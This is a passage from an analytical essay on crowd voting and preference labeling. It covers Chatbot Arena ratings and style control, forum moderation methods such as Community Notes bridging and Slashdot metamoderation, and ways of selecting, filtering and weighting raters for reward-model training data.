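The researchers see this as a sign of overfitting, meaning the model learned the quirks of one test instead of improving in general. Arena correctly replied that an AI judge's verdicts on 500 fixed prompts don't show how people on the site would vote.

The results can also be read more favorably, since real people wrote those prompts and the model became much better at answering them while losing at most about two points on the exam. For a developer whose customers resemble Arena's users, that would be a good trade. The two tests can't show how well the model would do for other people, because most of what they ask doesn't resemble an academic exam either.

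Part of the gain may come from familiarity with the prompts. Of the prompts that Cohere's models received through Arena in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January, so a company that has one month's prompts already has some of the next month's. This is a problem for a ranking meant to test models on new questions, but it would not harm the people asking them.

### Allowing for style

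Arena's voters tend to favor answers with headings, lists and bold type, so a developer can gain votes by changing how a model presents its answers. The site tries to separate this from the rest of an answer's appeal with a method it calls style control. It adds features of presentation to the Bradley-Terry formula, in much the same way that Movva and colleagues added length to theirs:

P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + exp(-(r_A - r_B + c × style difference)))

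The votes determine both the ratings and c, which measures how much voters value a given style. If a model wins often, but mainly when its answers have more formatting than its opponent's, the formula attributes some of those wins to the formatting and lowers the model's rating.

Movva and colleagues' 19-point win-rate change for this kind of formatting gives a rough idea of how much it could matter. Between otherwise equal models, the more formatted answer would win 59.5% of the time. If a model had the more formatted answer in 30% of its contests and the less formatted one in 15%, with no difference in the rest, its overall win rate would rise from 50% to about 51.4%, or ten rating points. In November 2026, that gain would have lifted a model from seventh place to a tie for third.

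Subtracting the points a model gains from style isn't always right. A numbered list can make instructions easier to follow, in which case voters are rewarding something useful. Style control also corrects only for the features it measures, so a model that wins votes through flattery keeps its advantage unless the formula includes a measure of flattery. And because the method only reanalyzes votes already cast, it can't show how voters would have judged the answers if they had read more carefully.

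### A few careless or hostile votes

With ratings this close, a small number of bad votes might change the order. Singh and colleagues cite research by Zhao and colleagues and by Min and colleagues suggesting that strategic voting can raise a model's rank on Arena. They also cite a study by Huang and colleagues in which attackers worked out which model had written a reply. Arena tries to prevent manipulation by testing for bots, limiting votes from each internet address and checking for suspicious voters.

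Careless votes do little damage if they are random. If coin flips replaced a tenth of the votes, a 24-point lead would shrink only to about 22 points.

The result is very different if the careless voters lean the same way, perhaps because they skim and choose the reply with more headings. Based on their ratings in November 2026, the first-place model would win 53.4% of the votes in a direct contest with the seventh-place model. If a tenth of the voters always chose the lower-ranked model for such a reason, the leader's share would fall to 48.1% and the order would reverse. Just 6.5% of the votes would produce a tie, or about one vote in 175 for two models separated by two rating points.

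The exact thresholds would vary because real ratings combine contests against many opponents, but they depend on the proportion of biased votes, not the number. An attacker with a fixed supply of fake accounts would therefore have less influence on a larger site. Growth doesn't reduce the bias from skimming if new visitors skim as often as existing ones.

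## Which community moderation methods have evidence behind them?

If recruiting more voters doesn't remove a bias, a community can change what people may post, who may vote, or how it counts the votes. The large forums that coped well with growth, such as r/NoSleep, had active moderators throughout, so it is hard to tell how much the moderators contributed. The table ranks the main methods from strongest evidence to weakest.

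| Method | Best evidence | What researchers measured |
|---|---|---|
| Posting the rules | Randomized trial on one large forum | Rule-following and participation |
| Rewarding agreement between opposing camps | Randomized surveys and a before-and-after comparison | Readers' beliefs, perceived helpfulness and polarization |
| Hiding scores and shuffling the order | Experiments, mostly outside ordinary forums | Influence of scores and position on choices |
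| Rationing, labeling and reviewing votes | Records from two sites | Members' agreement, speed and coverage |
| Strict removal of comments | Correlations and case studies | Satisfaction with moderators and amount of discussion |
| Reputation thresholds | One site's own vote counts | Ratio of upvotes to downvotes |
| Separate votes for quality and agreement | Indirect survey evidence | Whether people answer the two questions differently |

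Only the second method has much evidence about quality, which comes from tests of whether the chosen texts corrected readers' mistaken beliefs. A forum can be civil, orderly and popular with its members even when its voters pick the wrong answers.

### Posting the rules

*Posting Rules in Science Discussions Prevents Problems & Increases Participation* (Matias, 2016) describes a trial on r/science, which in 2016 had 13.5 million subscribers and about 1,200 volunteer moderators, who removed roughly half of all comments by newcomers. A scientific journal published the trial in 2019. For 29 days, software put a notice at the top of randomly chosen discussions. The notice warned that moderators would remove jokes, memes, abuse, off-topic comments and medical advice, according to Pacific Standard's *A Simple Way to Reduce Harassment in Online Discussion Groups*. The moderators hid the notices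 from themselves so that they wouldn't judge those discussions differently.

The trial covered 2,190 discussions and 18,264 comments by newcomers. Without the notice, a newcomer's comment had a 52.5% chance of following the rules, as judged by the moderators. The notice raised that chance by about eight percentage points. It also increased the number of newcomers' comments by 70% on average.

The notice probably gave moderators more work. Suppose newcomers would have written 1,000 comments without it, of which moderators would have removed 475. With the notice, they would write about 1,700, and moderators would remove about 665. The number of acceptable comments would nearly double, from 525 to 1,035.

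Matias couldn't tell whether the notice changed how people behaved or attracted different people, because the software recorded only those who commented. The trial also counted all removed comments together, so it doesn't show whether the notice reduced jokes. A comment that follows the rules may still be wrong or unhelpful.

Other messages have been less effective. *Promoting civil discourse on social media using nudges* (Celadin, Panizza and Capraro, 2024) tested seven messages on 4,081 people using a simulated social media feed. The messages included reminders of social norms and appeals to empathy, and none significantly changed how much people engaged with harmful posts. Participants saw a general message once, on entering the site. The notice on r/science named specific offenses, appeared in the discussion itself and came from moderators who could enforce it, which may be why it worked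 better.

### Rewarding agreement between camps

Community Notes, which began in 2021 as Birdwatch, lets volunteers on X (formerly Twitter) write short notes that add context to misleading posts. Other volunteers rate the notes as helpful or unhelpful. At first, a note appeared publicly if at least 84% of its ratings were "helpful", so a political camp with enough members could approve any note it liked. In February 2022, the company switched to an algorithm that looks for agreement between people who usually disagree, an approach called bridging.

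Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, give the formula that the algorithm uses to predict how rater u will rate note n:

predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u·f_n

A rating of 1 means "helpful" and 0 means "unhelpful". The first term, μ, is the general tendency of raters to choose "helpful", and i_u is the individual rater's leniency. The two f terms place the rater and the note on a scale of viewpoints. When both are on the same side, the product of the f terms is positive, which raises the predicted rating. The remaining term, i_n, is the note's helpfulness after allowing for leniency and viewpoint.

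The model finds the values that best reproduce all the past ratings, which places people who tend to like the same notes on the same side of the scale. The model isn't given any rater's party. A note appears publicly if its i_n is at least 0.40.

Suppose 90 raters belong to one camp, with f_u = 1, and 10 belong to the other, with f_u = -1. For simplicity, let μ + i_u equal 0.2 for every rater.

| Note | "Helpful" in the larger camp | "Helpful" in the smaller camp | Overall | i_n |
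|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 of 90 | 0 of 10 | 90% | 0.3 |
| B | 72 of 90 | 8 of 10 | 80% | 0.6 |

For note A, the formula must predict 1 for the larger camp and 0 for the smaller one:

0.2 + i_n + f_n = 1

0.2 + i_n - f_n = 0

For note A, the solution is i_n = 0.3 and f_n = 0.5, so the model attributes much of the note's popularity to its viewpoint. For note B, both camps average 0.8, so i_n is 0.6 and f_n is zero. The new rule publishes B and rejects A, the reverse of the old rule. In this example, another 900 supporters from the larger camp wouldn't help note A, because the formula depends on each camp's average rather than its size.

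The real algorithm also pulls all these values toward zero, and it pulls the μ and i terms five times as hard as the f terms. It therefore explains ratings by viewpoint where it can and holds back notes that have few ratings. More raters help good notes appear because the ratings don't have to be as strong. In *Needs More Ratings*, Laprevotte (2026) calculates that for a note with ten ratings to appear, they must exceed what the raters' habits and viewpoints predict by an average of about 0.76, compared with 0.44 for a note with 100 ratings.

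Wojcik and colleagues, who worked at Twitter, tested the bridging algorithm by showing survey respondents misleading tweets, with or without a note. In December 2021, people who saw notes chosen by the algorithm were 41% less likely to agree with the tweet than people who saw no note, while those who saw notes chosen by the 84% rule were 22% less likely. Respondents also found the algorithm's notes more helpful, by about three percentage points among Democrats and ten among Republicans.

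The comparison probably exaggerates the advantage of bridging, because the researchers used the same survey to choose an algorithm, and the winner was probably partly lucky, as with model versions on Arena. A new survey in April 2022, with different notes, found a reduction of 26% but didn't include the 84% rule. We therefore have good evidence that the chosen notes informed readers, but weaker evidence that they did so better than notes chosen by a simple vote.

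*Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026) compared 8,805 notes from the months before and after the switch. Raters became less divided into two opposing camps, even when counting only contributors who were active in both periods. Ratings of other people's notes became more negative overall but less partisan. Contributors may have changed how they wrote and rated because the company had told them about the new rule, but other changes on the site could also have contributed.

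Bertani and colleagues also had ten people judge 160 of the notes. The average score rose from 15.5 before the switch to 28.8 after it, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. They suggest that notes may have improved, and their data are consistent with this but don't establish it.

The method also leaves most notes unpublished. Laprevotte reports that X publishes about 9% of proposed notes, on average 26 hours after the original post, when most of the post's eventual viewers have already seen it. Meta, which adopted a similar system in 2025, published only 6% and decided the system was too slow and too easy to manipulate to expand to more countries. In simulations that Laprevotte cites, a coordinated group of 5% to 20% of raters could keep a helpful note from appearing.

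Laprevotte proposes publishing a note once its ratings are stronger, on several measures, than those of notes X has published. Among 857,256 notes from 2025 and 2026, this rule would have published 35,945 that X did not. A separate group of raters, sampled to resemble the population, found these notes about as helpful as the ones that only X had published. Some of the delay therefore seems to come from X's cautious threshold rather than from bridging itself.

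Another limitation is that the algorithm uses a single scale of viewpoints. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) explains that X uses only one scale to avoid fitting chance patterns in the data. If raters split over politics and also over whether they like jokes, one scale may capture the first division and miss the second.

### Hiding scores and shuffling the order

The music experiments and the trials with Stack Exchange answers showed that visible scores and position can change people's choices. Hiding scores and shuffling the order should therefore produce more independent votes. Much less evidence exists about how doing this all the time affects a forum.

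Reddit moderators can put a discussion into "contest mode", which hides scores and shows comments in random order. In the public moderation logs collected for *Throwaway Accounts and Moderation on Reddit* (2025), moderators turned on contest mode 16 times and removed 5,685 comments. Each use affects a whole discussion, so the difference in impact is smaller than the counts suggest, but these moderators clearly didn't use it routinely.

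The obvious cost is that readers lose a quick way to find good answers, unless the site shuffles them only for early voters.

### Slashdot's rationed votes

Slashdot, a technology news site, changed its moderation several times as it grew, as its founder Rob Malda, writing as CmdrTaco (1999), recounts in *Slashdot Moderation*. At first, the staff deleted annoying comments themselves. When they could no longer keep up, Malda picked about 25 moderators, and then 400 more from people whose comments those moderators had rated highly. The site soon revoked the powers of several dozen of the 400 for abuse. Malda concluded that the system could expand further only if each person had less power.

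Slashdot began giving ordinary members short turns as moderators. They had to be logged in, read the site regularly and have a good record, and the newest accounts didn't qualify. Each moderator got five points, and each point could raise or lower one comment's score by one, on a scale from -1 to 5. Unused points expired after three days. Moderators couldn't use points in a discussion in which they had commented.

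Every vote on Slashdot came with a reason, such as "Informative", "Funny" or "Offtopic". Other members then marked a selection of votes as fair or unfair, a process Slashdot calls metamoderation. Moderators whose votes were often marked unfair could lose their turns as moderators.

A member's record, or karma, depended mainly on how moderators had rated their comments. The site's rule on jokes seems to have changed. According to Slashdot's 2003 FAQ, a "Funny" vote raised the comment's score but didn't improve the author's karma. A later page, *Karma, Thresholds, Abuse, etc*, lists funny comments among those that improve karma.

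The older rule let readers promote a joke without giving its author a better chance of becoming a moderator. This could stop a taste for jokes from reinforcing itself, but Slashdot gives no figures on whether it did. Jokes could still reach the top of the page. Slashdot's *Moderation and Metamoderation* illustrates the label "Overrated" with a knock-knock joke that has reached the maximum score.

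Lampe and Resnick (2004), in *Slash(dot) and Burn*, examined two months of records from 2003, covering 489,948 comments, 293,608 votes and nearly 1.6 million reviews of votes. Reviewers agreed with the vote in 92% of the reviews, and agreed more often with upvotes (94%) than with downvotes (77%).

These figures show that members shared a sense of what deserved a good score. But the reviewers belonged to the same community as the moderators and saw each verdict before judging it, so they may have shared the moderators' biases.

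Moderators usually didn't correct each other's unfair votes. When at least two-thirds of reviewers considered an upvote unfair, another moderator voted the other way only 34% of the time. For unfair downvotes, the figure was 40%. Metamoderation affected who could vote in future but didn't change the comment's score.

Late comments also got little attention. Moderators rated 59% of comments in the first fifth of a discussion, 25% in the middle fifth and 7% in the last fifth. The gap remained when the researchers controlled for length, anonymity and the author's karma, though late comments may still have been less useful. Among comments that received a vote, the typical wait was 22 minutes for early comments and 288 minutes for late ones, by which time most of the discussion was usually over.

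Lampe and Resnick couldn't tell from the records whether moderators overlooked these comments or followed earlier votes, and they point out that the remedy depends on the cause. The site can highlight comments that need attention if moderators are overlooking them, but it would have to hide earlier votes if moderators are copying one another.

### A smaller site with the same system

Navarro and Simon (2008), in *Barrapunto vs. Slashdot*, compared Slashdot with Barrapunto, its much smaller Spanish-language counterpart.

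| Measure | Barrapunto | Slashdot |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 34,070 | 1,120,000 |
| Users who moderated | 1.8% | 2.1% |
| Comments that received a vote | 18% | 28% |
| Rated comments with both upvotes and downvotes | 10% | 15% |
| Commenters who also reviewed votes | 8% | 31% |

Users of Slashdot, the larger site, rated a greater share of comments and had far more people checking their votes, while Barrapunto had less open disagreement. These results don't show which site's votes were better. Barrapunto readers also had less need for ratings to find the best comments, because a typical story there had about 21 comments, compared with 257 on Slashdot.

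The Slashdot figures match those that Lampe and Resnick collected in 2003, several years earlier, so the comparison is less direct than it looks. Navarro and Simon also conclude that Barrapunto's moderators were more active, but they compare Barrapunto's average of 8.8 votes per moderator with Slashdot's median of 7. Slashdot's average was 13. The sites also differed in language and membership, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of size.

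### Strict removal

r/AskHistorians, known for deleting answers that don't meet its standards, wasn't always strict. According to *Towards Intersectional Moderation* (2023), its founder preferred a hands-off approach, and the early members' habits were enough to encourage thorough answers. As the forum attracted more users, those habits stopped being enough.

In *I run the world's largest historical outreach project*, Gilbert (2020) interviewed moderators and members of a history forum and examined every comment, including the deleted ones, in a discussion of sexual photographs taken in front of uniformed men. The question that opened the discussion received 15,023 upvotes. The person who asked it got an answer, and participants said they had learned from the discussion, but moderators had to deal with abuse from users who saw the deletions as censorship. The study shows how strict moderation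 works and what it demands of moderators, but it doesn't test whether looser rules would have changed the quality of the answers.

Larger studies of removal have mostly measured outcomes other than quality, such as users' opinions of moderators. *Perceptions of Moderators as a Large-Scale Measure of Online Community Governance* (Weld, Leibmann and colleagues, 2024) used a language model to classify 1.89 million posts and comments in which Reddit users discussed their own moderators. Removing an additional 3% of content was associated with a nine-percentage-point rise in the negative share of this discussion in most types of community, but not in news communities.

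This measures public satisfaction, and people whose comments are removed have more reason to complain than readers who never see those comments. The model also classified only 72% of test examples correctly. Still, the results suggest that members may not welcome strict moderation. Members were more positive where each moderator had less to handle, and where moderators had been active in the community before taking the job.

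Satisfaction may also depend on how long someone has been a user. *Improving Online Community Governance at Web Scale* (Weld, 2025) describes surveys in which newer Reddit users rated the quality of their communities about half a point higher on an 11-point scale than longtime users did. Longtime users may remember better communities, or they may have become harder to please.

Removal also takes more work as a forum grows. In *Bottom-up Systems at Scale*, Bhattacharya, Yoon and colleagues (2024) compared 107,006 subreddits and found that comments and removals both increased faster than the number of active users. At the rates they report, a subreddit with ten times as many active users would have about 13 to 15 times as many removals. Since comments increased at a similar rate, the extra removals don't show that the typical comment was worse.

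*Shaping Online Dialogue* (Fang, Yang and Zhu, 2023) found bans on jokes in 26 of 100 large subreddits. Across 967 subreddits, it found that more rules restricting content, including rules against jokes, led to more interaction between users, but it didn't assess whether the discussions became more informative.

Researchers can test moderation by randomly assigning people to moderated and unmoderated forums. *Disentangling participation in online political discussions with a collective field experiment* did this with six subreddits, using moderated, paid and ordinary versions to try to make political discussion more civil and encourage quiet members to join in. A similar experiment with factual questions could test whether removing jokes helps voters find the best answers.

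### Reputation thresholds and separate votes

Stack Overflow requires members to earn the right to cast certain kinds of vote. Stack Overflow's *The Value of Downvoting, or, How Hacker News Gets It Wrong* reports that in 2009 a member needed 100 reputation points to cast a downvote. Each downvote took one point from the voter and two from the post's author, while an upvote gave the author ten. Members could cast up to 30 votes a day.

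By March 2009, members had cast 1,251,020 upvotes and 122,141 downvotes, which the company took as a sign of responsible downvoting. But the ratio doesn't show whether they downvoted the right answers, and there is no comparison with the same site without the threshold. Thresholds also rely on reputation earned from earlier votes, so if a community rewards jokes, its funniest members may gain the most influence.

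LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI, lets readers vote separately on a comment's overall quality and on whether they agree with it. A reader can therefore vote up a careful argument while disagreeing with its conclusion. Slashdot similarly considered separating the direction of a vote from its reason, but decided that this would complicate voting and invite abuse.

There is little direct evidence on whether separate votes improve rankings, but people answer related questions differently. Wojcik and colleagues asked survey respondents whether a tweet was accurate and whether they agreed with its main claim. Among people who saw no note, the correlation between the two answers was only 0.45. Notes clearly reduced agreement but had no significant effect on perceived accuracy, so a survey that asked only about accuracy would have missed the benefit. Some of the difference may be random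 error, and the survey didn't involve voting on comments.

### Using these methods in preference labeling

Developers already use several of these methods under other names. Written instructions for contractors serve the same purpose as posted rules, and paid annotators usually work without seeing one another's choices. Bai and colleagues used separate tasks for helpfulness and harmlessness, which resemble LessWrong's separate votes for quality and agreement.

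Rationing each rater's comparisons would also be simple. Five contractors supplied about half of *WebGPT*'s comparisons, whereas no unpaid Slashdot moderator cast more than 164 of the site's 293,608 votes. A cap would keep one person's habits from dominating the data, but it could also limit how much the best raters contribute.

Asking voters for a reason would help with cases like the 70 votes for "Move the sofa". If most of those voters chose "Funny" as their reason, a developer who wanted cleaning advice could set their votes aside. Some of the datasets that Movva and colleagues examined already include written reasons. A public comparison site could also repeat Matias's experiment by asking a random half of its visitors to check the facts before voting, then comparing both groups' choices with those of experts.

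Bridging could change the results more. In the earlier pool with 30% careful raters, giving the careful and casual groups equal weight would raise the accurate answer's share from 45% to 55%, the midpoint between the two groups' rates of 80% and 30%. But the algorithm would first have to identify the groups from past ratings, and it would not correct a bias that both groups share, such as a preference for long answers.

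Bridging-based ranking also needs more overlap between raters than many preference datasets provide. Wojcik and colleagues used only notes with at least five ratings and raters who had rated at least ten notes. A developer who buys one judgment per pair of answers would need to buy several.

X already applies bridging to text written by AI. Since July 2025, it has let people submit notes written by language models, which human contributors rate like any other note. Laprevotte also describes a system by De and colleagues that combines existing notes into new ones and scores them with a model trained to predict helpfulness. This model does much the same job as a reward model, but it scores short corrections to social media posts rather than answers to any user request.

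## Does choosing or filtering raters improve preference data?

A developer who commissions preference data has more control than a forum's moderators, because the developer chooses the raters. The developer can hire raters carefully, drop some of them or give their ratings less weight afterward, or recruit a broader range of people. Any of these methods can change the labels without improving them, and better labels may still not produce a better assistant. The most convincing test is to train the same model on labels produced with and without the method, but most research on raters examines only the labels.

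### Hiring and training a team

In the two best-known early projects, Ouyang and colleagues screened OpenAI's contractors partly by how often they agreed with the researchers, while Bai and colleagues did not select Anthropic's crowdworkers for agreement. Comparing the resulting assistants doesn't show whether screening helped, because the projects also used different models, tasks and instructions. The pools also differed demographically. *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that half of OpenAI's annotators were Filipino or Bangladeshi, whereas Anthropic's were largely white.

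Newer projects often hire raters for their knowledge of a subject. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) describes a dataset labeled by specialists in various topics and languages. Reward models trained on it had the highest scores at the time on the benchmarks RM-Bench and JudgeBench. Specialists' labels can therefore train a strong reward model, but showing how much the specialists added would require a matching set of labels from ordinary raters. The same paper notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI still hire human specialists despite having the strongest models, which suggests they find the specialists worth the money.

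Expert raters can be expensive. For *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), a test of reward models that handle images as well as text, researchers paid experts $250 an hour and had three of them judge each example. If each judgment took five minutes, a comparison would cost $62.50. Even these experts had trouble agreeing at first, and telling them to focus on major errors and omissions was key to improving agreement.

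Once a team shares a standard, adding members may change little. The annotators for *EditScore* (2025) ranked edited versions of images, and one pair's rankings matched the majority of the full expert pool more than 97% of the time. This is good evidence that two trained people could replace the team, but not that people who use image editors would agree with the team's rankings.

*Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) argues that reward models already outperform non-expert raters in many cases, so only the best annotations can improve them. Results from *Skywork-Reward-V2* fit this view, since carefully checked pairs improved its reward model but millions of unchecked pairs barely helped. But its checking process used verified human labels to guide AI annotators, so the improvement can't be credited to the choice of human raters alone.

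### Experts and general readers judging the same kind of text

Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, found that two rater pools gave opposite verdicts on human and AI writing. Several AI models and writers with graduate training wrote passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 acclaimed authors. Then 28 trained writers and 516 college-educated general readers compared human and AI passages without knowing which was which.

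The researchers gave the AI models instructions and examples in one setup, and in the other they also fine-tuned a model on an author's complete works. In the table, agreement is 0 at chance level and 1 when readers always agree.

| AI method | Readers | Chose the AI passage as better written | Agreement within the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions and examples | Trained writers | About 27% | 0.41 |
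| Instructions and examples | General readers | About 57% | 0.08 |
| Fine-tuning on the author's books | Trained writers | 58% | 0.67 |
| Fine-tuning on the author's books | General readers | 70% | 0.12 |

The first two percentages are converted from the odds ratios the researchers report. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the instructed AI's score would be about 1.0 lower than the human writers' based on the trained writers' choices, and about 0.3 higher based on the general readers' choices.

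The trained writers weren't necessarily right. They had also written the human passages, and although nobody judged their own work, they may have favored a style they had learned in similar programs. But they were reacting to something identifiable, because they tended to reject passages that an AI detector flagged, and clichés explained part of this tendency. General readers did not mark such passages down.

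Fine-tuning removed many of those clichés and brought the groups' judgments closer. The gap between experts and lay readers on writing quality shrank from 38.7 percentage points to 6.7 when *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) compared majority verdicts instead of individual choices. The choice of pool seems to matter most when texts have faults that only one group notices or minds.

Nobody in this experiment trained a model on either group's choices, so it shows only a difference in labels. That difference may not appear with ordinary chatbot answers. In the MultiPref data that Jha examined, ordinary inconsistency could explain all the opposite verdicts from experts and crowdworkers. MultiPref's experts had graduate degrees in the relevant field, according to *ResponseRank* (2025). Such a degree prepares someone less well to compare two answers than years of judging prose prepare someone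 to compare two passages.

Dataset labels can also suggest more expertise than the raters have. Arena marks about 5.5% of its preference data as "expert", but *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) explains that the filter selects sophisticated, specialized prompts. A person can ask a difficult chemistry question and still vote for the wrong answer. To see whether reweighted Arena votes make a reward model more accurate, the paper also tests the model on science and mathematics labels from automatic verifiers or hired specialists.

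### Removing inconsistent raters

Developers can also check raters after hiring them, by testing whether each rater judges similar material similarly. Ghafouri and colleagues did this with PRISM and with *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which the same 100 people rated the harmfulness of 150 requests to an AI on a scale from 0 to 100.

They first looked for pairs of very similar items rated by the same person, and called a pair inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points. In PRISM, 19.9% of 683 pairs were inconsistent, as were 35.7% of 673 pairs in PluriHarms. One PRISM rater scored the same polite reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. A PluriHarms rater gave 100 to one request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to another.

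Some of these differences may be reasonable. PRISM's raters saw replies from several models together, so a plain greeting might deserve a lower score next to a warmer one. The PluriHarms figure comes from only seven pairs of requests, and four of those pairs differed in ways that should affect the score. On the other three, which a researcher judged equivalent, 70.8% of the scores were within 15 points of each other and 16.7% were more than 30 points apart.

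The researchers used a different measure to decide whom to filter out. They sorted the PluriHarms requests into themes, such as self-harm and privacy, and calculated for each rater and theme:

inconsistency = variance of the rater's scores within the theme / variance expected in a random set of the rater's scores

A ratio near 0 means the rater gave similar scores to everything on that theme, while a ratio near 1 means the scores varied as much within the theme as in a random selection.

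This is a poor test of whether a rater holds stable views, because requests on the same theme can differ greatly in severity. Li and colleagues had a language model write 11 versions of each of thousands of requests, from completely benign to unambiguously harmful, and then selected 150 requests across that range. Consider two raters who would each give exactly the same scores again next week:

| Request | Rater who judges by theme | Rater who judges by severity |
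|---|---|---|
| Mild, about weapons | 90 | 20 |
| Serious, about weapons | 90 | 90 |
| Mild, about privacy | 20 | 20 |
| Serious, about privacy | 20 | 90 |

The rater who judges by theme has a ratio of 0 and looks perfectly consistent, while the rater who judges by severity has a ratio of at least 1. A filter would remove the second rater because they distinguish mild requests from serious ones.

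Ghafouri and colleagues split the raters at the median for consistency and found that the more consistent half gave harm ratings 13.2 points higher on average than the less consistent half. The full pool's average lies midway between the two halves, so removing the less consistent half would raise the average by only about 6.6 points.

The paper's headline figure of 18.6% changed verdicts probably combines two comparisons. The researchers repeatedly drew five raters and took a majority vote on whether each request scored above 50. Compared with drawing from everyone, drawing only from the consistent half changed the verdict on 17 requests, and drawing only from the inconsistent half changed it on 11. If all 150 requests counted, 17 is 11.3% of them, and the two figures together make 18.7%. Removing inconsistent raters would then have reversed about one verdict in nine rather than nearly one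 in five.

Li and colleagues did not compare their filter with removing half the raters at random, so it is unclear how many of the 17 changed verdicts were due to the filter. Random removal could also change many verdicts, because 64% of the requests came from the three middle levels of severity, where people disagree most.

The filter clearly produces different data, and the pattern isn't pure chance, because less consistent raters tended to give lower harm ratings (the correlation between inconsistency and average harm rating was -0.65). But we can't tell whether the filtered data are better, since there is no answer key for how harmful the requests really are, and stricter ratings aren't automatically more accurate. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering would improve a reward model. They also found that demographic and psychological traits barely predicted inconsistency,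 so a developer couldn't use them to screen out inconsistent raters when hiring.

Showing raters the same item twice is a more direct test. The researchers suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each rater's items, with at least 15 to 20 repeats per person. Repeating 5% of 10,000 judgments at $0.50 each adds $250 to a cost of $5,000. With so few repeats per person, only very unreliable raters stand out, because someone who repeats 80% of their choices in the long run would usually match on 13 to 19 items out of 20.

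### Removing doubtful comparisons

Many developers clean the data without evaluating the raters. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) dropped the 22% of samples on which raters disagreed and their preferences roughly canceled out, because near-zero preferences might add noise to a reward model. But if the aim is to learn what people like, an even split is useful information, and dropping it makes the raters appear to agree more than they did.

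*Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) applied 13 cleaning methods to four preference datasets, some with human labels and some with AI labels, then trained a small Llama model on each version and compared the results. Most studies of raters lack this kind of test. The most successful method removes a comparison if most of six existing reward models score the rejected answer higher.

The table shows the average score that a separate reward model gave to the trained models' answers. Scores are comparable within a row.

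| Dataset | No cleaning | Six-model vote, pair removed | Six-model vote, label reversed | One AI judge, pair removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 6.00 | 7.29 | 7.01 | 6.11 |
| UltraFeedback | 4.11 | 4.25 | 4.03 | 4.19 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 6.32 | 8.48 | 3.18 | 6.93 |
| HelpSteer2 | 6.51 | 6.83 | 5.46 | 5.66 |

Removing the doubtful pairs helped on all four datasets, but reversing their labels made three of the four models worse. Yeh and Li read 50 of the doubtful HelpSteer2 examples and found many poor prompts, such as bare greetings and vague questions. Reversing the label can't fix a comparison in which neither answer is better. Movva and colleagues had more success reversing Arena labels, but they targeted a specific fault, votes against proper refusals.

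These results are the best evidence that filtering can improve a trained model, but I have two reservations. First, AI judges did nearly all the scoring, and people checked only 50 examples. If reward models tend to score responses similarly, a model trained on data filtered using six of them will naturally score well on a seventh. Second, the benefit depended on the training algorithm. With a different one, the same cleaning lowered the HelpSteer2 score from 6.92 to 4.31.

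The experiment also removed comparisons rather than raters, so it gives little guidance on which raters to keep. If the reward models had learned the majority's preferences, the vote would discard a minority's sincere preferences along with mistakes.

### Weighting raters by estimated reliability

A developer can give some raters more weight instead of excluding others. Dawid and Skene (1979) developed the classic method for this in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, to estimate how often individual observers made errors in patient records when nobody knew the true answers.

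Their method starts with a guess at the right labels, such as the majority's choice on each item. It estimates each rater's error rates by comparing their answers with those labels, uses the error rates to improve the labels, and repeats both steps until the estimates barely change.

Passonneau and Carpenter, in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, work through an example with three raters. Suppose that the two possible labels are "harmful" and "safe", and that 20% of answers are harmful. The method has already estimated how each rater behaves:

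| Rater | Says "harmful" when the answer is harmful | Says "harmful" when the answer is safe | Vote on this answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 40% | Harmful |
| 2 | 65% | 30% | Harmful |
| 3 | 90% | 20% | Safe |

The next step is to multiply the share of answers of each type by the probability that the three raters would vote this way:

harmful: 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.10 = 0.00975

safe: 0.8 × 0.40 × 0.30 × 0.80 = 0.0768

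The probability that the answer is harmful is 0.00975 / (0.00975 + 0.0768), or about 11%, even though the majority said "harmful". The two raters who said "harmful" often raise false alarms, so their votes together count for less than the vote of the one who said "safe", who seldom misses a harmful answer. Most answers are also safe to begin with, which lowers the probability further.

The method can get useful labels from cheap raters. Passonneau and Carpenter applied it to crowdworkers' judgments of which dictionary sense a word had in a sentence, with up to 25 judgments per item. It produced confident labels for most items, even for words on which trained annotators had agreed poorly, and the crowdsourced data cost less than half as much as conventional annotation. This evidence is only about labels, in a task that plausibly has right answers.

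Items in preference data often have no single right answer. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on annotator disagreement, explains that methods in this family assume one true label per item and treat disagreement as unreliability. Suppose a minority disagrees with the majority on 40% of items because of different values. A minority rater who never makes a careless mistake will appear to be right only 60% of the time. With two equally common labels, the method weights each vote by the natural logarithm of p/(1 - p), where p is the rater's estimated accuracy. This rater's weight is 0.41, about a seventh of the 2.94 given to a majority rater who is right 95% of the time.

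*NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) simulated 150 annotators split 80-20 into a majority and a minority. The Dawid-Skene method and several related methods recovered the majority's views well, but missed more of the minority's views as the groups disagreed on more items. These methods can also miss the views of careful raters when most of the pool prefers wit to accuracy. Passonneau and Carpenter acknowledge that Dawid-Skene can't separate truth from lies if too many annotators always give the wrong answer.

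Raters can also be weighted by how attentive they seem. *Users as Annotators* (2025) estimates chatbot users' attentiveness from how often they favor the stronger of two models. This avoids penalizing users for disagreeing with other raters, but a user who sincerely likes the weaker model's style could still look inattentive.

### Recruiting more widely and keeping groups separate

If a narrow pool causes the problem, a developer can recruit a broader one. PRISM and Community Alignment both did this, but comparing them can't show what recruitment changed because their raters saw such different answers. Ali and colleagues better isolated the effect of the raters in their experiment, and found consistent but small differences between models trained on different groups' ratings.

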